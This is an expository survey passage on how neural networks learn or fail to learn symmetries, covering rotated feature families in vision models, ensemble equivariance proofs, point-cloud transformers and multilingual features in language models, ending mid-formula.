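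*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) warns that the choice of test images can also distort measures that compare patterns of similarity. It tests ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-Tiny and DINOv2 on 360 rotated versions of a single handwritten Japanese character, which has few symmetries. A zero would look much the same after some rotations, which could make a network seem more invariant than it is.

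When a robot controller's camera image rotates, the movements it outputs should rotate too. *EquiVLA* (2026) tested this on GR00T N1.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements, using 500 observations rotated by multiples of 45 degrees. The average error was 7.754, with a standard deviation of 3.572. That figure is hard to judge on its own, but making the model's visual features nearly equivariant reduced it to 0.284. Ordinary training had evidently left GR00T N1.5 far less equivariant than a modified design can be.

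## Explaining why training produced a symmetry or failed to

The simplest explanation for a learned symmetry is that the training data had it. A dataset is symmetric under a transformation if transformed examples are as common as the originals and their labels stay the same or change in a matching way. A mirrored photograph of a dog still looks ordinary, but one turned upside down does not. This difference would explain why Olah and colleagues found many horizontally flipped pairs but fewer rotated copies in the middle layers of InceptionV1.

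The explanation also fits the many rotated families in the early layers. Neurons there respond to a small part of the image, and small patches of photographs contain edges and curves in every orientation, but a patch large enough to contain a dog's head usually has a clear top and bottom. The same photographs can therefore be nearly symmetric under rotation for an early neuron and far from it for a later one.

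To test this, someone could train the same network on upright photographs and on photographs turned to random angles, then compare how far up the rotated families persist. Several experiments come close. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos concluded that data affect equivariance more than architecture does. Bökman and Kahl found that adding mirrored images to CIFAR-10 made the weights only slightly more symmetric, as expected if the original set of photographs was already nearly mirror-symmetric. The digit experiment of Bruintjes and colleagues fits the data explanation less well, because rotation equivariance in the early and middle layers was about the same for upright and rotated digits. Upright digits contain strokes in many orientations, though, which might be enough to produce that equivariance. None of these experiments follows feature families from layer to layer, so they support the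 data explanation only indirectly. Engineers also routinely add mirrored copies to training photographs, which makes it hard to separate the natural symmetry of photographs from the symmetry they added.

### Why an average of networks is equivariant

A single network trained on symmetric data may not become symmetric. Suppose a network consists of one ReLU neuron with two inputs, and the correct output stays the same when the inputs are swapped. Training takes its weights from (3, 1) to (5, 2). If every training example also appears with its inputs swapped, a second network that starts at (1, 3) must end at (2, 5), because its training is identical except that the two inputs are swapped. The networks output 5 and 2 for the input (1, 0), and 2 and 5 for (0, 1). Neither network is invariant, but their average output is 3.5 for both inputs.

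With random starting weights, both starting points are equally likely, so the average over all starts is invariant too. Nordenfors and Flinth (2024), in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, turn this idea into a general proof. Let $A$ stand for all the weights of a network and $\Phi_A$ for the function it computes. The proof has three steps:

1. Transforming the input has the same effect as transforming the weights in reverse and then transforming the output: $\Phi_A(g\,x) = g\,\Phi_{g^{-1}A}(x)$.
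2. If training uses every transformed copy of every example equally often, the weights $A$ and $gA$ have the same loss. Gradient descent from $gA$ therefore follows the transformed version of the path from $A$.
3. If $A$ and $gA$ are equally likely at the start, they remain equally likely throughout training.

Averaging the first equation over all networks then gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Phi_A(g\,x) = g\,\mathbb{E}\,\Phi_{g^{-1}A}(x) = g\,\mathbb{E}\,\Phi_A(x).$$

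The proof also covers training that picks transformations at random. It assumes that the distribution of starting weights is symmetric, which is usually true of Gaussian weights, and that applying the group's transformations to weights the architecture allows gives weights it also allows. A CNN whose filters may be nonzero only in an L-shaped region doesn't meet the second condition for rotations, because rotating a filter moves nonzero entries outside that region.

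Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, had already proved the result for infinitely wide networks. In this limit, training is equivalent to kernel regression, which predicts the output for a new input from its similarity to each training example. The similarity $\Theta(x, x')$, known as the neural tangent kernel, compares how the output at $x$ and the output at $x'$ respond to small changes in the weights. The average prediction after training for time $t$ is

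$$\mu_t(x) = \Theta(x, X)\,M_t\,y,$$

where $X$ contains the training inputs, $y$ contains their labels, and the matrix $M_t$ depends only on the similarities among the training inputs. For an MLP, these similarities don't change when the same rotation acts on both inputs. With full augmentation, rotating the training set only reorders it. Replacing $x$ with $gx$ therefore reorders the entries of $\Theta(x, X)$. This reordering passes through $M_t$ to the labels, where it has no effect because an image and its rotated copies share a label. Hence $\mu_t(gx) = \mu_t(x)$.

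Both proofs hold for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. In one experiment, Gerken and Kessel trained networks to predict the energy of a 5 by 5 grid of magnetic spins, which stays the same when the grid is rotated by a quarter turn. On random inputs far from the training data, the predictions of individual networks varied across the four rotations by 82% of a typical energy. The average prediction of a large ensemble of wide networks varied by about 0.8%.

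They also trained CNNs on rotated pictures of clothes and tested them on handwritten digits. The table shows how many rotated versions of a digit, including the original, received the same prediction as the original. All methods had roughly the same number of parameters.

| Method | Out of 4 | Out of 8 | Out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, no ensemble | 3.41 | 6.73 | 12.77 |
| Augmentation, ensemble of 100 | 3.85 | 7.72 | 15.24 |
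| Rotation equivariance built in | 4.00 | 7.71 | 15.08 |

The built-in method is exact only for quarter turns, because other rotations require interpolation. This lets the ensemble match it on the finer rotations.

Nordenfors and Flinth tested their condition on the architecture by training ensembles of 1,000 small CNNs on digits with random quarter turns. On photographs, which were not in the training data, an average of 3.89 of 4 rotated versions received the same prediction when the filters satisfied the condition, and 3.66 when they did not. The ensemble that violated the condition also started from an asymmetric distribution of weights. Violating both conditions therefore reduced agreement only slightly, and the theory doesn't fully explain why the effect was so small.

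We can infer little from these theorems about what any one network has learned. They apply even before training, when the weights are random and the ensemble's average is already equivariant. The ensemble can also be symmetric when none of its networks are. One network might have only a right-edge detector and another only a top-edge detector, so that the family of four exists across the ensemble but not in any single network. To show that a particular network is equivariant, researchers have to test that network.

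Augmentation alone may not make an individual network equivariant. In *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025), Nordenfors and Flinth show that it can when combined with regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training objective. In Bökman and Kahl's experiments, too, a penalty for differing outputs did far more to encourage equivariance than mirrored training images alone.

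### When a symmetry fails to extend to other classes

With full augmentation, the training data include every class in every orientation, but ordinary data rarely do. A child, for example, sees toys from all sides but heavy furniture mostly upright. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, asked whether a network trained on some classes in every orientation can recognise another class in an orientation missing from that class's training examples.

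Researchers rotated handwritten digits to eight evenly spaced angles and removed the upright images of one digit, such as 5, from training. An MLP, a CNN and a vision transformer all did well on new images in familiar combinations of digit and angle, but much worse on upright 5s, even after more than 1,000 passes through the data. Accuracy improved when the researchers used more angles, which placed rotated 5s closer to the missing ones.

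Kernel regression gives an explanation. Let $K$ be the Gram matrix of a set of images, which contains the kernel's similarity between every pair, and let $y$ contain their labels, +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A standard formula gives the size of the error on image $i$ after training on all the others:

$$\varepsilon_i = \left|\frac{(K^{-1}y)_i}{(K^{-1})_{ii}}\right|.$$

Now take one image from each class with all its rotations, and order them so that the classes alternate. Perin and Deny assume that $K$ is then circulant, so waves are its eigenvectors. The alternating labels form the wave of highest frequency, and $K^{-1}$ multiplies them by $\lambda_N^{-1}$, where $\lambda_N$ is the eigenvalue of that wave. Every diagonal entry of $K^{-1}$ equals the average of the inverse eigenvalues. The error is therefore

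$$\varepsilon = \frac{\lambda_N^{-1}}{\langle\lambda^{-1}\rangle}.$$

A case with only four images shows how the formula works. Take two images from different classes, each upright and upside down. Suppose each has similarity 1 to itself, $b$ to its own upside-down version and $a$ to both versions of the other image. The eigenvalues are $1+2a+b$, $1-b$ (twice) and $1-2a+b$, and the last of these is $\lambda_N$. If we leave out one image, the formula gives these errors:

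| Similarity within a class ($b$) | Similarity between classes ($a$) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.22 |

An error above 1 puts the image in the wrong class. In the first row, the missing image looks more like the other class than like its own upside-down version, so the prediction is wrong. Moving the classes apart or making the rotated versions more alike reduces the error. But the network does not learn from the other class that turning an image upside down preserves its label, because the kernel compares images only by a similarity that the architecture fixed in advance.

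If invariance is built in, the network treats an image and its transformed version as identical, so $b = 1$ in the formula. The eigenvalue $1-b$ becomes zero, its inverse becomes infinite, and the error vanishes. Perin and Deny prove that this happens for shifts in a CNN that averages over all positions at the end. A CNN that ends in a dense layer has no such guarantee, even though its convolutions are equivariant to shifts.

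The theory matched the behaviour of real networks fairly well. For pairs of digits with eight rotations each, it tracked the exact kernel error and, more roughly, the error of an ordinary trained MLP. With ten classes and 13 images per class, the predicted accuracy and the accuracy of a trained MLP both rose gradually as the number of angles increased, without the sudden jump one might expect if the network had discovered the symmetry. The match was worse for CNNs that average over positions, which had surprisingly low errors on rotated digits. Perin and Deny suspect that these networks use local similarities between an image and its rotated versions.

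They conclude that conventional networks lack a mechanism for learning symmetries that the architecture does not already contain. That is a strong conclusion to draw from experiments on one simple dataset and a theory in which the kernel never changes, because training does change the kernel of a real network. The conclusion is still compatible with the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Photographs show curves in every orientation, so the network could learn each detector from examples without extending a symmetry from one kind of curve to another.

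### Which symmetries small transformers learn easily

Transfer to unseen transformations worked better in another setting. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, trained small transformers to classify 3D objects. Each object was a point cloud, a set of points on its surface, and each point was one token. The networks had two blocks, one attention head per block and about 51,000 parameters. They had no position encodings, so the order of the points could not affect the output.

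The researchers trained separate networks on objects that they had shifted, rotated, reflected, scaled, or changed by a combination of these. All these transformations preserve angles. The researchers also tried three groups of transformations that do not, because they include stretching and shearing. For each group, they varied the number of transformed copies per object and measured accuracy and how much transforming an object changed the predicted class probabilities.

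The ModelNet10 dataset contains ten kinds of everyday object. A strongly sheared chair may no longer look like a chair, so poor results on this dataset could come from damaged examples. The researchers therefore built a second dataset with five classes: a sphere, a ring, a double ring, two separate spheres and two linked rings. Stretching doesn't change the number of holes or the links, so the labels remain correct under every transformation in the study.

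The networks needed the fewest transformed copies for single angle-preserving transformations, more for combinations, and the most for groups that include stretching and shearing. Accuracy on these last groups remained lower even with many copies. On ModelNet10, shifts and scaling were easier than rotation. These results rank the symmetries by difficulty, but the study does not show that one network learns them in this order during training.

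Santos-Escriche and colleagues attribute the difference to the transformer's bias toward transformations that preserve angles. But the groups also differ in size. Scaling has one adjustable number, and shifts and rotations have three each. The two combinations they found harder have six and seven, and the groups with stretching have eight, nine and twelve. A fixed number of random copies covers a larger group more thinly, which they give as one reason combinations are hard. This could also explain part of the gap between the angle-preserving groups and the others, so a fair test would compare groups of the same size.

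A network that is exactly invariant to shifts and to rotations is also invariant to their combination, since $f(t(Rx)) = f(Rx) = f(x)$ for a shift $t$ and a rotation $R$. But trained networks are only approximately invariant, and their errors can add up. The same attention layers also have to meet several requirements at once. Using two or four heads helped only slightly, and the heads did not specialise in different transformations.

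### Transfer to larger transformations

To test transfer, the researchers trained on small transformations and tested on larger ones:

| Transformation | Training range | Unseen range |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, with or without reflection | 0° to 90° | 90° to 180° |
| Shift | 0 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Scaling | 1 to 1.5 times | 1.5 to 2 times |

They compared the transformer with two other networks of about the same size that also ignore the order of the points. DeepSets processes each point separately and adds up the results. PointNet also has modules that can learn to turn an object into a standard orientation. PointNet did best overall, with the transformer close behind. When objects were shifted, the transformer's predictions changed much less than PointNet's, and its accuracy on the unseen range was slightly higher. DeepSets' accuracy fell almost to chance on unseen shifts, but all three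 networks handled scaling well. In another experiment, on predicting molecular properties, the transformer again extended what it had learned, though less reliably for shifts.

Perin and Deny's vision transformer failed at a task that sounds similar, and two differences may explain this. First, they removed one orientation from a single class, so the network had to distinguish the missing images from familiar images of other classes in the same orientation. In the newer study, every class lacked the same range of orientations. Second, the inputs differed. Rotating a point cloud multiplies each point's coordinates by the same small matrix and preserves the distances between points, whereas rotating an image moves its content among hundreds of pixels. A network that receives coordinates can therefore compute quantities that rotation doesn't change much more directly.

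### How the transformers become invariant

A network can learn rotation symmetry through its attention scores. The score between points $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^{\top} B\,x_j$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the points' coordinates and $B$ is a learned matrix. If $B$ is a multiple of the identity, the score is proportional to the inner product of the two points, which doesn't change when both points are rotated or reflected together. The attention map, which contains the weights each point gives to the others, then doesn't change either.

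The condition on $B$ can be looser. The rotation only has to preserve the differences between each point's scores, because adding a constant to all the scores of one point doesn't change its attention weights. For example, if the points are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and $B$ counts the first coordinate double, the first point gives scores of 2 and 2. A quarter turn moves the points to (0, 1) and (−1, 1). The first point's scores become 1 and 1, so its attention weights stay the same. The second point's scores change from 2 and 3 to 1 and 3, so its weights change.

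In transformers trained with 16 rotated copies per object, the attention maps barely changed when the researchers rotated new objects. This correlation agrees with the proposed mechanism but does not confirm it, because a network that first rotated every object to a standard orientation would also have stable attention maps. Santos-Escriche and colleagues say they trained reduced models containing only the parts relevant to each symmetry, but they show no results from such a model for rotation.

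For shifts, the proposed mechanism measures positions relative to a landmark. Suppose three points on a line have positions 2, 5 and 9, and the landmark is the second. Subtracting its position from each gives −3, 0 and 4. If all the points move by 10, to 12, 15 and 19, these differences stay the same. A transformer can do this subtraction if every point attends to the landmark and the attention layer outputs the landmark's position with its sign reversed. The residual connection then adds that output to each point's original position.

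In the examples shown, attention in the first block of the trained networks concentrated on a single point, often the same one after a shift. The attention output also pointed against the input to which the residual connection adds it. The concentrated attention is evidence against two alternatives, subtracting the average of all points and comparing each point with its neighbours. As a stronger test, the researchers trained reduced models with and without residual connections. Only the models with residual connections could become invariant to shifts and classify the objects accurately. A reduced model without them could still solve the same task when the objects were scaled instead of shifted, so removing the connections doesn't simply disable the network.

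For scaling, the proposed mechanism relies on LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a token's activations and divides by their standard deviation. It gives the same result for (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30), apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the denominator. The residual connection counteracts this invariance because it carries the unnormalised values past LayerNorm. A reduced model with only attention and LayerNorm became invariant to scaling and solved the task, so these parts are sufficient. In the full transformer, the attention output in the second block was larger than the residual values, which reduces the influence of those values. The evidence that the full model depends on this mechanism is again correlational. DeepSets also handled scaling well, so LayerNorm is evidently not the only way to handle it.

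| Symmetry | Proposed mechanism | Reduced models | Activations of full models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Attention based on inner products | None shown | Attention maps stay stable |
| Shift | Subtracting a landmark | Residual connection needed | Attention on one point, output opposes the input |
| Scaling | LayerNorm | Attention and LayerNorm suffice | Attention output outweighs the residual in the second block |

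The reduced models show what a transformer can or cannot learn with certain parts, but not what a full transformer does after training. Finding that out would require intervening in the trained network, for example by moving its attention to a different landmark and checking whether the later layers still receive usable relative positions. Santos-Escriche and colleagues leave such interventions to future work.

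They also trained transformers on tasks where the output should rotate with the object, such as predicting the direction in which the surface faces at each point. The attention maps were again nearly invariant under rotation. If the attention weights don't change and the vectors they average all rotate together, the result rotates too. The learned matrix that produces these vectors doesn't preserve rotations for every input. On test objects, however, rotating the object hardly changed the inner products between the vectors, as would happen if the vectors rotated together. The network had therefore learned a rule that works for objects like those in its training data, but its weights lacked the exact symmetry that would make the rule work for all inputs.

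### Learning a symmetry or building it in

Scientific models have recently moved from built-in towards learned symmetry. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the 3D structure of proteins, had rotation and translation equivariance built into its architecture. AlphaFold 3 dropped this constraint and relies on augmentation. Santos-Escriche and colleagues list several later models for molecules and materials that did the same, and explain that augmentation has given similar performance with less computation and simpler code. Exact equivariance can also be a disadvantage if noise or measurement errors make the data only approximately symmetric.

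AlphaFold 3's success shows that a leading model can do without built-in equivariance, but not that removing it improved the model, since other parts of the design also changed. To isolate the effect of built-in equivariance, researchers need to train networks with and without it on the same task, varying the amount of data and computation. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) examines this question. The comparison needs to account for data and computation separately because a network without built-in symmetry can compensate by training on more transformed copies of the same examples, which takes more computation but no new data.

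In theory, approximate symmetry could be much easier to achieve than exact symmetry. Any function can be made invariant by averaging its output over transformed copies of the input. Tahmasebi and Weber (2025), in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, compare how many transformations this average needs. For some classes of functions, exact symmetry requires as many transformations as the group contains. Approximate symmetry requires a number that grows only with the logarithm of the group's size, multiplied by a factor that depends on the permitted error. For example, there are 3,628,800 ways to reorder ten objects, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 15. The result concerns averaging and doesn't show that gradient descent will find an approximately symmetric network, but it suggests that a limited number of augmented copies might be enough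 when small errors are acceptable.

Whether small errors are acceptable depends on the use. Gruver and colleagues argue that designers can be more selective about building in equivariance, since many practical problems need only approximate symmetry under small transformations. But they also found that learned equivariance was weaker on unfamiliar data. Built-in equivariance holds there too, apart from effects such as interpolation and aliasing. It is also safer when some classes appear in only a few orientations, as in Perin and Deny's experiment, and nobody can generate the missing ones.

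Santos-Escriche and colleagues add that augmentation's recent success may depend on the symmetries involved. Models of molecules and materials mostly need invariance or equivariance to shifts, rotations and reflections, which are among the transformations that their small transformers learned most easily. AlphaFold 3's success is therefore weak evidence that augmentation would work as well for problems whose symmetries include stretching or shearing.

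## Looking for families of parallel features in language models

Few transformations change every sentence by a single rule, the way rotation changes every image. *DiffCSE* (2022), a paper on training sentence representations, notes that useful transformations are less well established for language than for vision. Researchers therefore have to specify a transformation before they can claim that a language model has learned a symmetry.

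### Which transformations act on sentences

The table lists some candidates, with the change in activations that would count as a match.

| Transformation | Can we undo it? | Can we combine it? | Matching change in the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating | Roughly, but a round trip can change the wording | Roughly | Features for one language hand over to their counterparts |
| Exchanging two names throughout | Yes | Yes | Features for the two names exchange activations |
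| Adding 1 to a number | Yes | Yes, but any family of features covers a limited range | Each feature's activation moves to the next |
| Swapping gendered words | Not always | Only for a fixed list of word pairs | Masculine and feminine features exchange activations |
| Paraphrasing | No fixed rule | No | None, for features that track meaning |

Moving a sentence further along in a text is a poor candidate because the transformer architecture already supplies part of that symmetry.

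Gender shows how quickly a simple swap runs into trouble. In English, "his" and "him" both become "her", so the swap loses information. In German, changing a male teacher to a female one also changes the article and any adjectives, and a table is masculine with no feminine version to swap it for. Basu, Sattigeri and colleagues (2022), in *Equi-Tuning*, avoid these problems by fixing a list of word pairs, such as man/woman and he/she, and leaving all other words alone. If $g$ makes the swaps, they require that

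$$P(g X_2 \mid g X_1) = P(X_2 \mid X_1),$$

where $X_1$ is the start of a text and $X_2$ is its continuation. The probability of "dad" after "he is a" must then equal that of "mom" after "she is a". This is a genuine group action with a testable prediction, but a good model of English should not always satisfy it. If "pregnant" is not on the list, for example, the formula requires it to be equally likely after "he is" and "she is". Basu and colleagues also offer a relaxed version that exempts some words.

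Some swaps on the inputs have no counterpart on the outputs. Petrache and Trivedi (2024), in *Generalized grammar rules and structure-based generalization beyond classical equivariance*, discuss an example from SCAN, an artificial dataset that pairs commands with action sequences. "Run left and walk" means turn left, run, walk, while "run left after walk" means walk, turn left, run. They point out that no word-by-word exchange in the output can reproduce the effect of replacing "and" with "after".

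No action on the output sequences can reproduce the effect of exchanging "and" with "after" in the commands. "Run left" and "turn left and run" both produce the sequence turn left, run. The exchange leaves the first command unchanged but turns the second into "turn left after run", which produces run, turn left. As with the single edge detector, two inputs with the same output have different outputs after the transformation. Petrache and Trivedi propose replacing group actions with grammar rules, such as the rule that "$x$ after $y$" produces the actions for $y$ followed by those for $x$. They make a good case that groups are too narrow for grammar as a whole, although some smaller parts of language may still have a group symmetry.

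A group can also be too large. *Theory of Hallucinations based on Equivariance* (2023) proposes that an ideal language model should be equivariant to any consistent, invertible relabelling of its tokens. Taken literally, this would prevent the model from encoding any facts. A relabelling can swap "Paris" and "banana" while leaving every word of "The capital of France is" unchanged, so the model would have to give both the same probability as the next word.

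### The three neurons for "die"

Nanda illustrates neuron families in language models with neurons that detect whether the token "die" is in English, German or Dutch text. The example goes back to Anthropic's 2022 work on softmax linear units, an activation function intended to make neurons easier to interpret. In that work, three early-layer neurons responded to "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively, and none of them responded to the English word.

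The evidence for these neurons came from reading the texts that activated them most strongly. The researchers did not translate sentences and compare the neurons' responses, or check whether the three neurons had matching weights. They called their investigations of individual neurons quite superficial. They mainly measured something else, the share of neurons for which a person could find a plausible meaning within a minute or two. The new activation function raised this share from about 35% to 60% in all but the largest model. The researchers later lost confidence in this measure because it relied on the texts that activated each neuron most strongly.

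They also noticed many early neurons for "token X in language Y", and suggested that these might form a family and offer a way to find equivariance to language. But translation is the wrong transformation for the "die" neurons, because the word means different things in the three languages:

| English | German | Dutch | Afrikaans |
|---|---|---|---|
| the woman | **die** Frau | de vrouw | **die** vrou |
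| the man | der Mann | de man | **die** man |
| that woman | jene Frau | **die** vrouw | daardie vrou |

Translating "die Frau" into Dutch should deactivate the German neuron without activating the Dutch one. Translating "der Mann" into Afrikaans should activate the Afrikaans neuron even though the German one was inactive. These neurons respond to the same spelling, so the transformation that might exchange them is keeping the token and changing the language around it.

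Three neurons would not be enough to establish even that. The token "in" is also a word in all three languages. If the model treats the languages symmetrically, it should have three neurons or directions for "in" as well, one per language, and swapping one language for another should swap the matching members of both sets. Otherwise, the model may only have learned three separate detectors for one ambiguous spelling.

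### Shared features and language-specific features

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. They replaced the model's dense layers with a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and predicts those layers' outputs from a dictionary of features. This let them estimate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They found features for "opposite" and "small" that were active in several languages. They also found features for an opening quotation mark in a particular language, which helped determine the language of the answer.

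With invented activations, the idealised version looks like this:

| Prompt | Opposite | Small | English quote | French quote | Chinese quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| French | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Chinese | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Translation leaves the first two features unchanged, so they are invariant, but it moves activation among the other three, as it would in a feature family. The researchers described the mechanism as a combination of language-invariant and language-equivariant circuits.

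The real features were less consistently shared across languages. Of the 27 features in the groups the researchers called multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three. The interventions provide stronger evidence that the model uses shared features. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features and activated "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model produced a suitable synonym in each language. They set the synonym features to six times their normal activation, though the effect appeared at about four times in all three languages. Replacing features for "small" with English-derived features for "hot" also worked across languages, and replacing the early language features changed the language of the answer.

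They also measured feature overlap beyond these prompts, dividing the number of features active on both a paragraph and its translation by the number active on either. Relative to the overlap between unrelated paragraphs, this overlap was higher in the middle layers than near the input and output. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different alphabets.

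Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, investigated why this overlap grows with the length of the text. Longer samples might let more features fire for unrelated reasons, so they compared single sentences from paired English and French paragraphs. They found more overlap between last sentences than between first ones, and the reverse for unrelated paragraphs. They concluded, in what they describe as a preliminary result, that the model builds a richer representation of meaning as it processes more text.

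Overlap measures invariance, and a perfect family lowers the overlap. In the table above, the English and French prompts share two of four active features, a score of 0.5, even though translation follows an exact rule. A low score near the input or output could therefore come from well-organised families or from unrelated features.

The same problem affects the measure used by Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. For each feature $f$, they calculated the share $p_l(f)$ of its active sequences that were in language $l$, and scored it by the entropy

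$$H(f) = -\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f)\,\log p_l(f).$$

The score is 0 if a feature fires in only one language, and about 1.61 if it fires equally often in all five. In the 12-layer models, scores were low in early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the output, whatever the share of English. Llama 1B, which was trained separately, showed the same pattern, but 4-layer models did not. This supports the idea that middle layers share features across languages, at least in small models. But five features that each fire in only one language all score 0, whether they represent one word in five languages or five unrelated topics.

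Many language-specific features respond to the language itself. Harrasse and colleagues found a few that were active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in their language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that language-specific features, mostly in middle to late layers, can identify the language of a text about as well as fastText, a standard tool for the task. Translating a text from French to English shifts activation from the French detectors to the English ones almost by definition, so these detectors form a family only in a trivial sense. A more informative family would have many features for each language, and the same change of language would map each feature to its correct counterpart.

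The dictionary may also affect whether a researcher finds shared features or families. Suppose a model represents "cat" in French as the sum of two directions at right angles, one for cats and one for French, each of length 1. A dictionary with both directions needs a total activation of 2, while one with a single feature for "cat in French" needs only 1.41. A penalty on total activation therefore favours the combined feature if the dictionary has room for it. Representing 1,000 words in five languages this way takes 5,000 features instead of 1,005. A larger dictionary could therefore turn shared features into an apparent family without any change in the model, just as it can divide a continuous curve into more detectors.

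### Whether counterparts have matching weights

The circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku are not symmetric across languages. If they were, a shared "large" feature would have equal weights to the English word "large" and to its French and Chinese counterparts, and the English and French quotation features would have matching effects. Instead, the shared features have stronger direct effects on English words, while other languages rely more on features for producing a particular word in a particular language. The English quotation features work largely by suppressing features that suppress the English answer. The researchers concluded that English is the default output language.

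Harrasse and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in their models and in Llama 1B, where dominant languages had fewer of the features that are active on most tokens. They also report no systematic bias towards English in how features align, which seems to conflict with English being privileged. Both can be true if the shared features are no closer to English than to other languages but lead more directly to English output.

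Their interventions show that the language features play a causal role, but not that they are exact counterparts. Replacing one language's late-layer features with another's greatly improved the ranking of the correct word in the target language. But to make that word the top prediction, they usually had to change additional features or adjust the strength of the intervention. If the features were exact counterparts with matching weights, exchanging their activations should have been enough.

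Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked whether language models use shared circuits when English and Chinese form words and sentences by the same process, and different circuits when the languages differ. They studied two tasks in monolingual and multilingual models, and report evidence that models use the same circuit where the process is the same. In a multilingual model, this is evidence of a shared, invariant mechanism rather than a parallel copy for each language.

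On current evidence, the middle layers contain many shared features, and the features around them include language-specific ones that resemble families. The weights in the best-studied example are not symmetric, and nobody has reported testing whether a single rule matches language-specific features across a large vocabulary.

### When behaviour lacks an expected symmetry

Behaviour can rule out an exact symmetry without any inspection of features. In one SCAN task, the training set contains commands such as "walk twice" but uses "jump" only by itself. Basu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older kind of language network, on this task. It scored 99.1% on familiar kinds of command and 0% on new commands that combined "jump" with other words. They then made the network equivariant to exchanging "jump" and "run" by averaging its outputs over the swap:

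$$M_G(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} g^{-1} M(g\,x).$$

Here $M$ is the original network and $|G|$ is the number of transformations. The score rose to 97.9% after brief further training, so the symmetry was useful even though ordinary training had not produced it.

Training can also extend a symmetry that is already there. *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment* (2022) describes a model with built-in equivariance to a group that cycles through SCAN's four verbs. For a command such as "walk after run", this guarantees equal treatment of only 4 of the 16 possible verb pairs. During training, all 16 came to have the same likelihood, so the model learned the rest of the symmetry in its outputs.

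Harrasse and colleagues traced one failure in Arabic to a missing group of features. The model trained on 90% English could not correctly complete "the opposite of 'men' is" in Arabic, where it lacked the features for "men and women" that it had in most of the other languages. Adding those features to the Arabic computation restored the correct answer. The features were also present in Arabic when English made up only 50% of the training data. In another task, the features were present but too weak, which the researchers attribute partly to the tokeniser splitting Arabic words into small fragments.

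**Order of answer options.** Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question should reorder their probabilities in the same way. The permutations form a group, so a model that does this is strictly equivariant at its output. Researchers reported in 2023 that language models often failed to do this. Suppose a model gives the right answer a score of 2 and the wrong answer 1.5, but adds 1 to whichever comes first. With the right answer first, the scores are 3 and 1.5, and the model chooses correctly. With the wrong answer first, the right answer scores 2 and the wrong one 2.5, so the model chooses the wrong one. Averaging over both orders gives the right answer 2.5 and the wrong answer 2, which removes the effect of position. Four options have 24 orders, but four cyclic shifts are enough to put every option in every position once.

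The **reversal curse** is the failure of a language model that has learned "A is B" to also learn "B is A". In 2023, researchers fine-tuned models on invented facts in which a name came before a description, and found that the models often could not supply the name when given the description. The models could reverse a fact stated in the prompt, so the problem is that training on one order does not reliably carry over to the other. Similarly, Perin and Deny's networks did not extend rotations from familiar digits to a new one.

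Both reports cover models from 2023, so they cannot establish how models from 2025 and 2026 behave. Repeating the old questions would be a weak test of newer models, because they may have been trained on a well-known fact in both orders, or they may write out reasoning that recalls the fact in its original order and then reverses it. Testing them on invented facts, with and without written reasoning, would separate these explanations. Tests of option order also need repeated runs with the order unchanged, because a model that samples its answers can change its choice by chance.

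### An experiment on language-specific families

Translation becomes a group action on a finite set of sentences when each sentence has fixed English, French and Chinese versions, and $g$ takes English to French, French to Chinese and Chinese back to English. Because the versions are fixed, applying $g$ three times always returns the original sentence. Researchers can then test whether the same rearrangement of features describes all three steps for every sentence.

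Researchers could build short test sentences from several hundred nouns, verbs and adjectives. Choosing words that are a single token in all three languages would avoid the problem with fragmented Arabic words. Speakers of each language should check that the sentences have the same meaning. The set should also include words with the same spelling but different meanings, like "die", to distinguish families based on spelling from those based on meaning.

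Each sentence also needs variants in its own language. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) provides an example, with 64,093 sentences grouped around 1,400 originals. Some variants keep the meaning, and others change an entity, a relation or a negation. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) likewise requires invariant features to stay stable under paraphrase and to distinguish different meanings, which rules out features that never change.

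**Matching features.** Researchers should use half of the words to match features and reserve the other half for the test. A feature that responds to a word in every language matches itself, and every other feature has to be paired with a counterpart. The matching has to use how activations vary from word to word, because choosing features by how much their average activation differs between translations would mostly find language detectors. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) chooses features by this average difference, using 1,000 sentence pairs per language, which suits its aim of controlling the output language. To predict responses to unseen words, the matching also has to rely on features that respond to groups of words, such as animals or past-tense verbs, since a feature for a single word gives no information about others.

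**Score.** Let $\tilde a(c, L)$ be the activations for content $c$ in language $L$, after subtracting each feature's average in that language. A detector that responds equally to all French text then contributes nothing. If $P$ is the rearrangement of features from English to French, the score on the reserved words is

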